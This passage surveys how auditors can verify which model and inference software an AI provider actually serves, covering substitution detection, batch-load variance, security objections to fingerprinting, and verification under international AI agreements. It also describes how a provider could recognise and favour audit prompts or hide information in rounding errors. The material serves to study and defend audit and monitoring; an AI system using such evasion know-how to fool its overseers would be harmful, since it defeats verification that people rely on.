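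A provider may answer requests on different systems, for honest reasons or to hide a cheaper model. Averaging all the replies weakens the evidence that some came from a different system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that, for a large Llama model, model equality testing did no better than chance when the provider replaced 20 percent of replies with those of a compressed version.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many requests an auditor needs in this situation. If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, and the substitute gives itself away on a share q of them, the auditor needs about

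m = ln(1/δ)/(εq)

requests to reduce the chance of seeing no sign of it to δ. With ε = 0.1, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 60 requests. With q = 0.05 it is 600. The formula assumes that honest replies never trigger the same sign. If they do so 5 percent of the time, 60 honest replies would contain about three false signs, and the auditor would have to compare rates instead, which takes more requests. In experiments with a 4-bit model, q varied with the prompt and the model, so there is no single value to plan with.

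Newer tests handle mixtures better. In simulations, Fang and colleagues had a 95 percent chance of detecting a substitute model that answered 15 percent of requests. Miao and colleagues directly estimate the share of requests answered by the substitute. These tests are meant to detect a different model, and Fang and colleagues designed theirs to tolerate differences in deployment, so such tests would be a poor way to find a second attention backend in a fleet.

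An auditor who doesn't know the server's batch load can run the reference systems under changing load to measure how much variation to expect. Chauvin and colleagues did this by mixing 16 test prompts with 48 random ones. Allowing for this variation avoids false alarms but hides small differences between backends. A cooperative provider can instead record the batch size or use batch-invariant kernels.

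An auditor can run a proprietary kernel that a company distributes in binary form, or probe its arithmetic as Badash and colleagues did for tensor cores. Neither approach works for a kernel that never leaves the provider's servers, so the provider would have to install it on a machine that the auditor trusts.

A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts could treat them better than ordinary requests. Fixed benchmarks and one-letter prompts are easy to recognise, so auditors should keep using new prompts that resemble normal use. Moonshot AI published only half of its tool-call requests, which would allow it to compare a vendor's results on the published and unpublished halves. The best remedy is to check ordinary requests after the provider has answered them, but this requires stored seeds or other records.

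Providers can also hinder an audit without intending to. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had started requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made their one-token checks more expensive.

### The security objection

A method that lets a customer identify a server's software also lets an attacker do so. Wimbauer and colleagues cite several serious vulnerabilities from 2026 in vLLM and SGLang, including some that could let an attacker run code on the server. Knowing which inference engine a server runs helps an attacker choose which flaw to try. Hiding the engine does not remove its flaws, and an attacker may still try several. Installing security updates protects a server even if an attacker can identify its software.

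Wimbauer and colleagues consider it unrealistic for all providers to use the same hardware and software, though doing so would remove the signal. As a partial defence, they discuss adding noise to the model's weights or inputs. The noise would have to be strong enough to change the answers to several yes/no questions that the model otherwise answers consistently. They think this is acceptable for most everyday uses but perhaps not for medical decisions or the control of dangerous equipment.

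Noise also harms honest auditing. A tolerant check would have to accept larger deviations, so an FP8 cache could go undetected, and exact comparison would be impossible. A provider could avoid most of this by generating the noise from a secret seed and giving the seed to an authorised auditor, who could then reproduce the noise, but ordinary customers would still be unable to check.

Limiting the length and number of prompts is easier and has little effect on the quality of replies. But an attacker can spread requests over several accounts, while an auditor who follows the provider's terms has to wait or collect less evidence. Such a limit could hinder auditors more than attackers unless the provider exempts approved auditors. With an exemption, however, the provider knows which requests belong to the audit.

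### Verification between distrustful parties

An international agreement to restrain AI development can require more evidence than a customer can demand. Cankaya assumes that each state may be a "covert adversary", which obeys the rules only when it is likely to be caught breaking them. Statistical checks can limit how much information such a state hides in apparent rounding errors but can't reduce it to zero, so he wants the records needed for exact recomputation.

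A customer has to send test prompts, which the provider might recognise. A treaty verifier can instead sample past requests from the records, so the monitored state would have to comply on every request. Cankaya estimates that recomputing his sample of 3,200 requests takes about one hundred-thousandth of the computing power used to serve a day's traffic on OpenRouter, assuming every model there uses 100 billion parameters per token.

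A customer only wants to know whether the provider ran the right model on their requests. A state verifying a treaty may also need to know that its rival did nothing else with the monitored chips, which is harder to establish. Recomputation alone cannot show this, so the agreement would also have to provide for monitoring network traffic. Closed weights are less of an obstacle if both states can agree on secure machines for the recomputation.

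A false accusation would do more damage between states than between a customer and a vendor, who can stop doing business with each other. An honest operator can fail an exact check by forgetting to record a software update, so an agreement between states would need a procedure for correcting records before either side treats a mismatch as a violation.
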